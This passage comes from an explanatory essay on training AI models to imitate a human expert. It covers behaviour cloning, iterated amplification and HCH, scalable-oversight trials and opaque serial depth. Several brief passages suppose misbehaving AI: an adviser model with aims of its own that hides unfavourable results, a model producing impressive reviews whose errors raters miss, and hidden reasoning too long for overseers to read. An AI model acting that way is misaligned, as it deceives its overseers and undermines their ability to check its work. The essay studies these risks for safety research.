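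Hannah might continue the bad reply with "In fact the plan doesn't say where they come from, so ask", and the copy would learn to recover in the same way. The bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the copy itself gets into and u is the most harm a single mistake can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can usually rescue a reply within a sentence, u is small, and the bound grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

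DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time because every round needs fresh answers. This matters less when the expert is another model. In on-policy distillation, a smaller model writes text and a larger one, the teacher, indicates at each point what it would have written next. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among recent models whose developers use this method.

However, *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) finds that the teacher's advice can be noisy or even misleading on text the teacher would hardly ever produce, and that this can lead the smaller model into bad habits such as repeating itself. The paper proposes drawing the practice text from a blend of the two models. A person might have the same trouble. If Hannah is given half a page of confused reasoning that she would never have written, she may have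 no settled way of continuing it and would probably prefer to start again.

### When length stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that Ross and Bagnell's bound, for years a standard argument that recorded answers are not enough and the expert has to stay available, is a weaker argument than it looked. The T² in the bound comes from starting with an error rate per step and multiplying up to the whole reply. The error on a whole reply can instead be bounded directly, because the log losses of its pieces add up to the log loss of the whole, so minimising their sum fits the probabilities of whole replies.

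For an expert who always gives the same answer, their inequalities limit the chance that the copy departs from her anywhere in a reply to

8 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

n is the number of training replies, |Π| is the number of different functions the model could end up as, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The length of the reply does not appear. The 0.1% in the earlier calculation was therefore misleading in one respect, because it treated the error rate per piece as fixed. A reply twice as long also gives the model twice as many pieces to learn from, and the rate per piece can fall to match. The result assumes that the model uses the same adjustable numbers at every step, as today's language models do.

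Hannah is not perfectly consistent, so she has to spend more time answering. Halving the copy's shortfall takes about twice as many replies from a consistent expert, but can take four times as many from one whose answers vary. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no scheme for questioning the expert during training beats recorded answers in general. They still expect such questioning to help in particular cases. In one they constructed, the expert's first step is very hard to copy, but mistakes there are easy to correct at the second. If the copy is trained by questioning the expert, it learns the correction, whereas with only recorded answers it has to learn the hard step.

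All this rests on the large assumption that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues made sure of this in their experiments by giving the copy the same network design as the expert. Longer runs did not make the copy noticeably worse at controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game. They did make it worse at closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attributed to longer sequences needing a more complex network.

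In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that error again grows with the length of the answer when the assumption fails. Even if the best available model is close to the expert, training on the log loss can pick a model whose error is larger than the best model's by a factor that grows with length. Every objective that adds up a loss for each piece has this problem, including the ones used in methods like DAgger. Other methods could avoid it in principle, but the one Rohatgi and colleagues analyse takes too much computation to be practical.

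A model of Hannah almost certainly can't reproduce her exactly. Her replies depend on things missing from the text, such as what she read that morning, and Rohatgi and colleagues name such missing information as one way the assumption can fail. The bounds describe worst cases, so they don't predict how bad a 500-piece reply will be, but they do give her colleagues a reason to ask for short replies. At the same 0.1% error rate, only about 5% of 50-piece replies would contain an error.

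### Steps the copy cannot complete

If a model can't match Hannah, the kind of errors it makes depends on the training objective. This is the main argument of Christiano's *Against mimicry*, the Arbital essay in which he called plain copying seriously flawed. He grants that copying is attractive because a model that only ever does what its user would do won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. But that guarantee requires an exact match, and he expects most realistic systems to fall short of one in any rich domain.

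His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks but needs ten seconds, whereas it can knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, it therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

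The log loss shows why. Suppose the robot's chance of a three-second stack is fixed at a tiny number d. Its expected loss is −0.95 ln d − 0.05 ln q, where q is its chance of failing like the person. The robot can't change the first term, so it minimizes the loss by making q as close to 1 as possible. A slow, successful stack doesn't reduce the loss, because the person never produces one. Using a discriminator would lead to the same result, since it could immediately identify a ten-second stack as the robot's.

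Hannah's week in the library corresponds to the three-second stack in the robot example. A copy without a library can't complete that step, but unlike the robot, it can still produce her sentence about having checked the source. The useful reply would be "I can't check where the test problems came from, so find out before you run this." Hannah never writes that after a week in the library because she has already checked, so training on her week-long answers doesn't teach the copy to write it.

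Hannah's colleagues could partly close the gap by giving the copy a search tool and training it on her searches as well as her replies, so that it can complete more of the steps. They could also add some replies in which Hannah works without a library and says what she can't check. A measure that treated a slow stack as nearly as good as a fast one would solve the robot's problem, but nobody has a good general measure of how close one review is to another. Amplification makes the gap harder to close, because each added assistant lets Hannah do more things that a single copy may be unable to match.

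Christiano thought the sensible fallback was maximisation, for instance training the system to get the highest score from a rater who judges how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. A rater could give the slow stack nine out of ten. But he also wanted to avoid some of the problems of maximisation, and he left open the question of how to fix direct imitation.

### Training on an expert's ratings

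Ratings also take the expert's time, and reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on them, needs an enormous number. The model writes several outputs for each task, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Ye and Benton (2026) try to use fewer ratings in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. The expert rates a limited number of outputs and explains the ratings in writing. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions replace the expert's ratings during training. After a while, the main model's outputs get higher predicted ratings without getting any better by the expert's standard, so the expert rates some of the latest outputs and the second model learns from those ratings.

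One of Ye and Benton's two tasks is close to Hannah's work. They collected about 360 proposals for alignment research from two training programmes for researchers and kept 60 for testing. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be one that someone could follow to the letter in about a week, on a budget of $30,000 a month. The expert wrote a report on each plan and scored it from 0 to 100, where 0 was the level of an uninformed outsider, 50 a median alignment researcher and 100 a world-class one. In the other task, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories.

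In both tasks the "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans and Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories. Ye and Benton could therefore train directly on about 100,000 expert ratings, which raised the score by 18 points for plans and 39 for stories. They then measured how much of that gain each method recovered with fewer expert ratings.

| How the stand-in learned to rate | Experiment plans | Short stories |
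|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback, only the expert's instructions | 39% | 8% |
| Scoring guide in the prompt, based on the expert's feedback | About 35%, with 30 times fewer ratings | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's feedback | 100%, with 10 times fewer | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer |

*Share of the gain from direct training that Ye and Benton recovered, and the saving in expert ratings.*

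Fine-tuning the stand-in clearly worked better than prompting it. For experiment plans, the scoring guide did no better than the bare instructions, and putting five of the expert's full gradings in the prompt barely helped. But fine-tuning needed a lot of data. With Qwen3-8B, a small number of examples made the stand-in agree with the expert less than before, and only a larger set increased agreement. Choosing which outputs the expert should comment on, by the stand-in's uncertainty or its disagreement with the expert, did not help the prompted versions. The results for choosing Hannah's questions were similarly disappointing.

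The written comments mattered more than the scores. For stories, a stand-in that learned only from the scores stopped being a useful guide within 200 training steps after every update. One that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both. If Hannah spends fifteen minutes on a plan, she should spend them writing down what is wrong with it instead of deciding between a score of 62 and 65.

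Even the reduced number of ratings is large for a person to provide. The smaller of the two fine-tuning runs for experiment plans began with 3,000 ratings and added 1,500 at each update. At fifteen minutes per rating, Hannah would need 750 hours for the first 3,000 alone, more than her whole budget for answering questions. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and they acknowledge that a model's feedback is simpler than a real expert's preferences. The 100% score came from Claude Opus 4.5, and no human researcher rated the plans.

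A plan Hannah would rate highly is also not necessarily one she would write. Ye and Benton wanted good plans and didn't need Haiku to resemble its expert. If Hannah rates reviews for quality, training will favour reviews that impress her, including ones whose mistakes she doesn't notice. To get a copy, she would have to rate each review by how well it matches the one she would have given, as Christiano described. She would need to work out her own answer first, so she might as well write it down and add it to the training set.

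## Helping the researcher before copying the answers

A copy trained on Hannah's fifteen-minute replies will, at best, review plans as well as she does in fifteen minutes. If she spent longer on each reply, she would have time for far fewer. In Christiano's scheme, she instead uses the copy as an assistant. It is worse than she is at reviewing plans, but it replies in seconds, so she may get much more done in an hour with it than alone.

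### One round with Hannah

Suppose Hannah gets the arithmetic plan again. She has an hour, and she can put questions to the copy. Her own question is what else could explain a higher test score, and she breaks it into smaller ones:

- Could 10,000 extra problems raise the score without the written steps?
- Could some of the test problems be among the worked solutions?
- Could the training have changed only the format of the model's answers?

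On the test problems, the copy replies that the plan doesn't name a source for the worked solutions and that such collections often take problems from public tests. Hannah asks what the team could check before training, and the copy suggests searching the solutions for the numbers that appear in the test. She drops the idea about formatting because the team's marking program accepts any format. Then she writes her reply: "Leaked test problems are the most likely explanation, followed by practice. Search the solutions before you train anything."

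Her colleagues store the plan with this reply and leave out the questions she asked. After several hundred plans, they train a new model on the pairs to write the final reply straight from the plan. If the training goes well, the new model does in seconds nearly what Hannah and the old copy did together in an hour.

In the next round, Hannah consults the new model. She still has only an hour per plan, but she can ask bigger questions. She no longer has to break "Where might this team's data overlap with its test?" into smaller questions, because the new model can answer it directly.

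The help doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their joint answers are still worth training on.

### Why the limit is HCH

Write H(M) for Hannah answering questions with model M to consult, and M₀ for the first copy. If every distillation were perfect, the later models would be

M₁ = H(M₀), M₂ = H(M₁) = H(H(M₀)), M₃ = H(H(H(M₀)))

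and so on. M₃ answers like Hannah consulting copies of herself, who consult further copies, who consult M₀. If the models eventually settle down, so that another round changes nothing, the result satisfies M = H(M). Such a model answers every question as Hannah would if she could consult that same model. This is HCH, humans consulting HCH.

If each Hannah works for an hour and asks three questions, a tree ten levels deep contains 29,524 Hannahs, and their hours add up to more than fourteen years of full-time work. The real Hannah doesn't have to work all those years, because each new model replaces everything below it in the tree.

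*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that in every round, a fast model has to predict the answers of a system that thinks for much longer, so it can succeed only where there is a quicker way to the same answer. HCH could play perfect chess by handing each possible move to another Hannah, who hands each counter-move to another, until the tree covers every possible game. The guide notes that a model trained by this loop could not play perfect chess. For reviews of experiments, a shortcut often seems plausible, since a reviewer who has traced a hundred data sets to their sources can often guess where the next one came from.

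### The experiment of 2018

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model can learn this way when nobody gives it correct answers and the answers it is trained to copy keep changing. Their model, X, started by answering at random, so the expert got no useful help from it and could answer only the easiest questions. X learned to copy those answers. With X handling the easy questions, the expert could answer slightly harder ones, which X learned next.

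An amplified answer still takes up the expert's time. To save it, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, H′, to predict the expert's decisions, meaning which smaller question to ask next and what to conclude from the replies. They expected H′ to need much less data than a model that has to solve whole problems. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The expert answered some questions with X's help, and the system recorded every smaller question, every reply from X and the final answer.
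2. H′ trained on these records.
3. H′ took the expert's place and, with X's help, answered many more questions.
4. X trained on the questions and answers that H′ and X had produced together.

The expert has to keep adding records as X improves, because X's replies change and H′ needs new examples of how the expert responds to them. With Hannah as the expert, 500 one-hour sessions, each with four questions and a final reply, would give H′ 2,500 decisions to learn from. Most of the training data for X would then come from H′, so if H′ failed to learn her habit of asking where the data came from, X would not learn it either.

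Nobody like Hannah took part in 2018, however. The expert was a short program that Christiano and colleagues wrote for each of five puzzles.

| Puzzle | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation up to 63 times | Halve the number of times, with one extra step if it is odd | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
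| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Move to a point on the way to the label and ask again | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

*The five puzzles of Christiano and colleagues. The splits for groups and networks are simplified.*

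A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Suppose it sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1. Where does 1 end up after 13 applications? Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the program asks X where 1 ends up after six applications, and X replies 3. It asks where 3 ends up after six more, and X replies 5. Then it looks up the single step from 5, which leads to 2. In symbols, with σ for the permutation,

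σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1))) = σ(σ⁶(3)) = σ(5) = 2

The answer is right because five steps return every item in this loop to its starting position, so 13 steps have the same effect as three.

Without X, this split would not reduce the number of lookups. The program would split each "six times" into two lots of "three times", take three single steps for each of those, and add the extra step at the end, making 13 lookups in all. But X learns to answer "six times" directly. It first learns two and three applications, which the program can manage by lookups alone. Once X has learned these, the program can use it to handle four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and eventually 32 to 63. After training, X doesn't have to keep to these splits, and it may well reach the answer in some other way.

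For networks, the program also used X in a way that involved little splitting. It asked X for the first step towards the destination, then got a second suggestion by asking X again or picking a neighbouring point at random. If both steps were possible, it asked X for the distance from each to the destination and kept the closer one. This improves even poor suggestions. Hannah could do something similar by asking her copy twice for another explanation and comparing the two.

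X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The calls in the table replaced tens of millions of correct answers. If the expert is a person, the project would be impossible without that reduction.

But we can't infer much from these numbers about how many decisions a model would need from Hannah. The program for permutations follows one short rule on every puzzle, whereas Hannah asks different questions about volunteers than about language models, and sometimes asks the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They also chose puzzles with known answers so that they could measure progress, but Hannah's colleagues have no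 such answers. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), explains that a real person would have introduced complications, and that OpenAI planned to involve people later.

### What has to be true of the questions

OpenAI assumes that the person in the loop can identify the smaller parts of a large task and do the smallest ones herself. To defend a computer network, for example, she might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. One of the smallest parts would be deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

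Splitting a question helps only if it makes the work easier, counting the effort of finding the split and combining the replies. Hannah could split "What else could explain the score?" into "What is the best other explanation?" and "How likely is it?", but the first is as hard as the original question. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* calls the general assumption that splitting makes the work easier the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, and warns that if it fails at any one jump in difficulty, progress may stop at that level. Even if a good split exists, Hannah may not be able to find it.

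The question also has to keep its meaning as it passes from copy to copy, because small changes at each level can add up. Suppose Hannah asks whether leaked test problems could explain the rise. A copy one level down asks whether the solutions and the test share many problems, and a copy below that asks whether they share any. The lowest copy answers "yes, two." If each copy passes up only the "yes", Hannah concludes that a leak explains the nine-point rise, which two problems could hardly cause.

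Ordinary mistakes add up in the same way. In the permutation puzzle, a wrong reply from X usually makes the answer built on it wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each distillation adds a 1% chance of error and that mistakes are independent. At the lowest level, X is right 99% of the time. At the next, two replies have to be right and the distillation has to succeed, so X is right 0.99 × 0.99², or 97%, of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 93%, 86% and, at the fifth level, 73%. Christiano and colleagues saw slightly lower accuracy at each new level, but training continued at every level, so the errors had time to shrink. Their program could also reply with a question mark when the answers from X contradicted one another, and Hannah should be able to do the same.

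### Whether research divides into small questions

The strongest reason to doubt the scheme is that research insight may not divide into small parts. Critics of factored cognition accept that many large tasks can be divided, as on an assembly line, but point out that the scheme has to split almost any question, including the smaller questions that arise on the way. If nobody can do one part in an hour, everything above it in the tree is held up. The success of human teams doesn't show that research can be divided this way, since a team can let one member go away and think for a month, which no Hannah in the tree can do.

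A tree of copies of a person with average mathematical ability, each with an hour to work, seems unlikely to find a proof of Fermat's last theorem, however many copies there are. The mathematicians who found one had spent years learning which questions were worth asking, while a copy who sees the problem for the first time has to choose her questions without that knowledge.

Hannah has a milder version of the problem. She may suspect a leak because, after seeing dozens of similar results, a rise of nine points seems to her too large for 10,000 examples. She can't easily ask a copy about that impression. If she asks about the results one by one, each will look reasonable.

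Defenders of the scheme reply that one person thinking for a hundred years also works on one smaller problem at a time, choosing each in light of what she learned from the last. A Hannah in the tree can do the same. The Hannahs can also keep notes, because a question can come with pages of background. On this view, the two approaches differ mainly in what gets written down. That difference still matters, because the person with a hundred years can use what she has learned without putting it into words.

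In a related dispute about organisations, Christiano and colleagues argue that copies are easier to coordinate than employees because they have no conflicting interests or office politics, and can work one after another when a job doesn't divide into simultaneous tasks. Human organisations often do much better than individuals even without these advantages. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Copies could separately estimate costs, reliability and the effect on different groups of passengers, and the person would decide how much each matters.

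The critics answer that well-meaning small firms have coordination problems too, because it is hard to tell how much somebody else's work is worth, or whose mistake caused a failure. They also worry that persuasive errors will spread. When a Hannah receives two conflicting replies, she passes the more convincing one upwards. An answer that reaches the top of a large tree has been chosen this way many times, so the tree may unintentionally select for answers that are well put instead of true. How much this matters depends on how often Hannah can check a claim instead of judging how it sounds. She can check whether the plan names a data source more easily than whether "this effect is usually small" is true.

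### Trials with people

Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step of it. Evans, who worked on the project, said when announcing the results that it involved no machine learning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Different judges rated the separate steps, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

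Judges who saw only the main claim got 20 of 51 right, no better than guessing. With the longest arguments, the method accepted one of 25 false claims but only 10 of 24 true ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%. These choices made a large difference because the judges disagreed so much about individual steps.

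The mistakes show how context gets lost. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but the evidence was spread over several passages and no short quotation made it clear. Hannah's impression that nine points is too much also rests on scattered evidence.

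Ought's trial tested only how people judge finished arguments. The experts who wrote them had read the whole review, and nobody had to discover anything. The trial suggests that splitting can catch some bad arguments, and that longer quotations and better instructions might help it catch more. But it can't show whether splitting could produce the insight Hannah's colleagues want from her.

A much larger trial also used language models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. In one arrangement, the model Gemini split each task into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these and answered the rest themselves. This nearly reverses Hannah's role, since the model splits the task and the person answers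 the remaining parts.

With this help, groups of three raters got 64.5% of the answers right, compared with 62.5% without it. But their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, and rose by 11.5 points on questions it got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the changes. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people tend to accept what is already written. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model had filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people had little to do but approve them.

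For Hannah's loop, this is more worrying than a low average because the next model trains on her final replies. If she accepts one of the copy's mistakes, it goes into the training data as her answer, and the new model will repeat it when she consults it in the next round. Her colleagues could have her answer some of the smaller questions herself before she sees the copy's replies, and measure how often she changes her mind afterwards.

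Comparing several suggestions didn't help people either. In another arrangement, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On a test about lying by AI models, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The program in the network puzzle improved on poor suggestions because it could check how far each point was from the destination, while the raters had only the model's reasons to go on. These raters were paid online workers, though, and Hannah knows her subject much better than they knew theirs.

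Some tasks may need another way to divide the work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision by speciality instead of splitting up the task. An expert who can't give the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one, and a model can learn from that. Hannah might say that a rise in the score isn't due to leaked problems, while a statistician says it isn't due to chance. Their judgement stays in the training data even though neither can review the whole plan, but the model learns from what several specialists rule out, so it isn't a copy of Hannah.

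### What followed in language models

The loop resembles how computers learned to play Go. In AlphaZero and a related method called expert iteration, a search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess, and the network then trains to predict the result of the search. The main difference, Christiano and colleagues explain, is that the rules of a game determine who won, so nobody has to judge what makes a move good. In their loop, the way the person combines the replies defines a good answer.

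In 2021, OpenAI added people to a loop of this kind to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into passages, a language model summarised the passages, and the model then summarised the summaries until only one was left. People wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of the model's attempts. At the higher levels, they could judge a summary against the ones below it without reading the book. Human judgement therefore shaped the summaries at every level. But the program did the splitting, and a book is already divided into pages and chapters, while the possible explanations of an experiment aren't marked out in advance.

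More recent training often amplifies a model by letting it think for longer. The model writes many long attempts at a problem, an automatic check keeps the ones with correct answers, and the model trains on those. Developers use this mostly for mathematics and programming, where they can check an attempt against a known answer or a test. A person chooses the problems and the checks but doesn't judge the individual answers. If the model trains to give the final answer without the long reasoning, the method is very close to one round of distillation. No such check exists for Hannah's question, so somebody would have to use her ratings or a model of them instead, and both would again take her time and introduce errors.

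*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the words "distillation and amplification" for a scheme that is further from Christiano's. It trains a smaller model on five million examples of DeepSeek, a larger language model, using software and websites over many steps. For each correct call to a program, the training data also include three plausible wrong ones, such as a booking for a date in the past. In a later stage, the smaller model sees a task, a failed attempt and a critique of it, and learns to write the corrected version. The loss is

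−Σ ln P(corrected answer | task, failed attempt, critique)

Because the input includes the critique, this stage teaches the model to repair an answer after criticism. In Christiano's loop, the model would be given only the task and would learn to produce the corrected answer at once. The model here also copies the larger model's behaviour instead of Hannah's. That may suit *SAGE-32B*, which aims at competence with tools, but there is no particular reason to expect a model trained this way to share Hannah's opinions.

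### A smarter adviser

In all these loops, the help comes from a copy of the person, a copy of another model or more time. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, has instead proposed giving the person a separately trained adviser that is slightly smarter than she is, a method he calls adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. The person follows strict rules about which advice to use because the adviser may have aims of its own, whereas Christiano's assistants are supposed to share Hannah's aims. A new model learns to imitate the person and adviser together, then takes the person's role with an even smarter adviser.

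Wyeth illustrates the rules with a bet. Hannah can take $6, or she can bet on a random one of ten sealed puzzles and receive $10 if its solution is 1 instead of 0. She can't solve the puzzles, so for her the bet is worth $5 and she should take the $6. Then an adviser solves seven of them and shows her that all seven solutions are 1. Even if the other three are all 0, the bet is worth $7, so she should take the bet.

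If the adviser shows her only five solutions, all of them 1, she should be more careful. It may have solved all ten and hidden the five that were 0, in which case the bet is still worth only $5. But suppose she knows that the other five puzzles are too hard for the adviser. Then it can't have chosen which solutions to hide, each of the five has an even chance of being a 1, and the bet is worth

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50

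So Hannah should assume the worst about whatever the adviser could have found out and left unsaid, and use ordinary probabilities for the rest. For example, if the adviser sends her three papers in which leaked problems raised a score, she should ask how many papers it read in which leaked problems didn't raise the score.

The proposal depends on rules that nobody has written yet. Wyeth wants a mathematical guarantee that following them won't harm the person on average, and he expects that one exists. Such a guarantee is easiest to imagine for advice that a computer can verify, such as a proof. A computer can't verify "Practice is a likelier explanation than a leak" in that way, and Wyeth leaves open how far the guarantee could extend to arguments short of proof. Developers would also have to keep each adviser only slightly ahead of the person it advises, which requires good tests of the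 adviser's ability.

Wyeth himself estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone carried out the plan correctly, and he has since come to doubt that it would work as it stands. The bet was worth taking because Hannah knew which puzzles were too hard for the adviser. But a language model does an enormous amount of computation during training, before anyone asks it a question, so it is hard to say what it can't already have worked out. Wyeth still thinks the proposal could be useful for theory, as an easier version of the problem of aligning AI.

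## The same answers from a different algorithm

Suppose the training succeeds completely, so that for every question Hannah's colleagues could ask, the copy gives each possible answer with the same probability as she does. The copy and Hannah then have the same question-to-answer function. They may still have different cognitive algorithms, meaning that they may go through different sequences of internal steps to get from a question to an answer.

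### One function, several procedures

A program can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, applying the formula n(n + 1)/2, or looking up the answer in a precomputed table. For n = 100, each method gives 5,050.

| Method | Work for n = 100 | A possible fault | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated addition | 99 additions | The program skips 37 | Every answer from n = 37 upwards is 37 too low |
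| Formula | One addition, one multiplication, one halving | The program leaves out the "+ 1" | Every answer is too low by n/2 |
| Stored table | One lookup | Someone mistyped one entry | One answer is wrong, by any amount |

*Three ways to compute the same function, and how each might go wrong.*

Someone who can only enter n and read the result can't tell which method the program uses, except perhaps by timing it, because repeated addition takes about twice as long for 200 as for 100. The answers differ only when something breaks or when n is larger than the last entry in the table.

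In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, implemented in neurons instead of electronics. Hannah and a perfect copy compute the same function, but they may differ in both algorithm and implementation.

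In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of the stored table, in which programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could talk sensibly about anything for an hour just by searching this list. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

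A version of Block's machine for Hannah would store her reply to every possible plan. If plans are 1,000 word-pieces long and there are 50,000 different pieces, the list needs about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, so its size doesn't refute him. But a real copy, with some billions of adjustable numbers, can't be such a list. To agree with Hannah on every plan, it would have to use regularities in her answers, though not necessarily the ones she uses.

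### Why training does not select Hannah's procedure

The training loss depends only on the probabilities the copy assigns to Hannah's words. If one setting of the model's numbers follows her reasoning step by step and another takes a shortcut to the same probabilities, both have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor the first. Which one the training finds depends on things unrelated to how Hannah thinks, such as the random starting values, the design of the network and any penalty the engineers put on large numbers.

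The network also differs from a brain in what it can do easily. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between word-pieces, and then a smaller network processes all the pieces at once. A transformer can therefore compare all the sentences in a plan with one another at once, whereas Hannah reads the plan from the top, forgets some of it and goes back.

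But the transformer has to finish in relatively few steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable output and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers. Operations that can happen side by side don't lengthen the chain. For example, adding 100 numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes seven steps instead of 99. The measure excludes enormous lookup tables, because with a large enough table any function needs very few steps.

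For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a limit of 11,662 steps at its maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps. If a neuron takes about ten milliseconds to respond to another, Hannah's fifteen minutes are enough for 90,000 responses in a row, and five hours are enough for 1.8 million. This comparison is rough, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs in one response, which would count as about a dozen steps in the model. Even so, a model that replies immediately can't go through hours of her thinking in the order she did.

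Training the model on more of Hannah's answers does not raise the limit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the non-profit Redwood Research, proposes a similar measure, defined so that ordinary distillation does not change it. Among models whose numbers are public, this measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

A different design could change it much more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a block of text all at once, then revises it several times. If a reader can learn nothing about the reasoning from the drafts, the chain of hidden steps may be up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding ordinary model. In normal use the chain would be about a third of that length, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions instead of the maximum of 48. If the drafts count as readable,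 the figure falls to 1.1.

Amplification doesn't make the copy follow Hannah's steps either, since her colleagues train the new model only on her final replies. In the 2018 experiment, Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to discard the splits, and wrote that it might solve the task "in a totally different way" from the human. They considered this an advantage, because dividing an interesting problem into independent parts can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. A model that had to copy the splits would be slowed down in the same way.

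### When slow thought has no shortcut

A faster procedure often exists because a network can do many operations at once. In the permutation puzzle of the 2018 experiment, following an item through 63 applications of the rule takes 63 lookups in a row. A network could instead apply the rule to all 64 items at once to find where two applications take each of them, use that result to find where four take them, and keep doubling up to 32. Since 63 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, it can move the item forward by each of these amounts in turn while working out the next, and finish in six steps. This takes 326 lookups in total, but the lookups within each step happen at the same time.

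Some slow computations have no equivalent that is fast enough. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of perfect chess, though Harth thinks shortcuts exist for a large class of tasks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a more ordinary case than chess, which might seem too extreme to matter for reviews of experiments. Their case is planning a series of actions when the result of each is partly random. A computer can solve a formal version of this problem in a manageable number of steps. But if certain widely believed conjectures in the theory of computation are true, no procedure of manageable size can solve it in a few sequential steps, even if it does many operations at once.

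Suppose Hannah judges a plan by working through forty changes to a training program, where the effect of each change depends on the ones before. If no shortcut exists, a copy that answers at once can't work out the result. It can still guess, for example from how often plans with that many changes go wrong, and the guess may be quite good. But it can't agree with her on every such plan unless it can write down intermediate results and read them back.

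In December 2025, Redwood Research reported that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately without writing out any reasoning, solved half of the mathematics problems that take people about 3.5 minutes. The human thinking time that models could match this way had been doubling every nine months. Reaching forty hours would take a little over nine more doublings, or about seven years at the same rate, but there is no strong reason to expect the rate to hold for that long. The human times are also uncertain, because Opus 4.5 estimated them.

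Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a wider range of questions and finds doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) This growth is about half as fast as on programming tasks where models may write out their reasoning. Redwood attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, and less to models doing more between one word and the next. A copy will therefore probably have to write at length before it can give the answers that take Hannah a week.

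### Two ways to add on a clock face

Someone who wants to know which procedure a network uses has to look inside it. The easiest networks to examine are small ones trained on arithmetic.

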